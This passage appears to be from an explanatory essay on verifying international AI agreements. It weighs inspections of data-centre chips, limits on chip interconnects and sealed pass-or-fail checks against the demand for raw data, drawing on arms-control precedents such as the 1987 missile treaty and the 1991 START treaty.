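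Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre now and leave cameras to show whether any are moved. They also favour limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast internal links but a very slow link to the outside. The slow link could still carry text to users, but the group couldn't take part efficiently in a large training run spread over many groups. The inspector would have to check the cables but not see the code, and Scher and Thiergart think existing technology would need only minor changes.

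### Whether a green light would be enough

Supporters of these systems can point out that arms control has never depended on perfect devices. Harack and colleagues cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for which engineers developed equipment that let American inspectors check missiles leaving a Soviet factory. Inspectors worked at far more sensitive places than a data centre, where a visitor mostly sees the layout of the building, the machines and the cables. Cameras and seals that show tampering would make inspectors more confident while revealing almost nothing about the computing.

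The two sides can also adjust the terms until both are comfortable. A prover worried about its latest model could have the checks run months later, when the secrets are worth less. States could begin with a few data centres and add more as they gained experience. A failed check could trigger a second one in another neutral country. A prover that cheated would have to fool the chips, network recorders, cameras, guards and its own staff at the same time.

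Sceptics can reply that a pass-or-fail result is poor evidence in a crisis. Suppose a sealed computer reports that China or the United States has broken an agreement. The accused government says that a chip malfunctioned, and the accuser can't show its allies the underlying data because it has never seen it. Cankaya treats this as a serious gap because the checks lose their deterrent effect if states can blame every failed check on a fault, but the agreement collapses if they treat every fault as a violation. The parties would need to agree in advance on how much more the accused must reveal at each stage of an investigation.

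States have demanded something closer to raw data before. The 1991 START treaty generally prohibited the United States and the Soviet Union from encrypting the measurements that their missiles broadcast during test flights, so that each could record and analyse the other's. The Norwegian inspectors in 2010 also wanted to understand the building for themselves. None of the three nuclear projects led a government to rely on an information barrier in a treaty. *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment* reports that satisfying both sides remains difficult after decades of work.

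Satellites and spies can find a large data centre or an unusual purchase of chips. But according to Harack and colleagues, they can't reliably and continuously track the computations inside a data centre, and no state would give a rival its model weights. A government that insisted on seeing everything would probably end up with no agreement and less information than the sealed computer would have provided.

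The two sides of this argument are partly addressing different questions, because intelligence is most useful for finding undeclared sites and private verification for checking declared ones. A state could accept a private check showing that a particular training run followed the rules, while continuing to look for hidden data centres by every means it has. It would be much less likely to accept such a check for military systems. Harack and colleagues think detailed rules on AI weapons would be verifiable only to a limited degree even after five years of work, because states are so reluctant to reveal how and where they use these weapons.

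A shared neutral data centre also needs a neutral operator, and states may find it harder to agree on the operator than on the hardware. Two agencies of one government could not fill that role, as China's agent-identity layer illustrates. Both sides would have to know what happens to the building and any data left in it if one of them leaves the agreement.

Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes and paying people to try to break the verification equipment. Harack and colleagues suggest open designs with large rewards for anyone who finds a flaw. None of this requires a treaty, and engineers began work on the equipment for the 1987 missile treaty years before the United States and the Soviet Union signed it.
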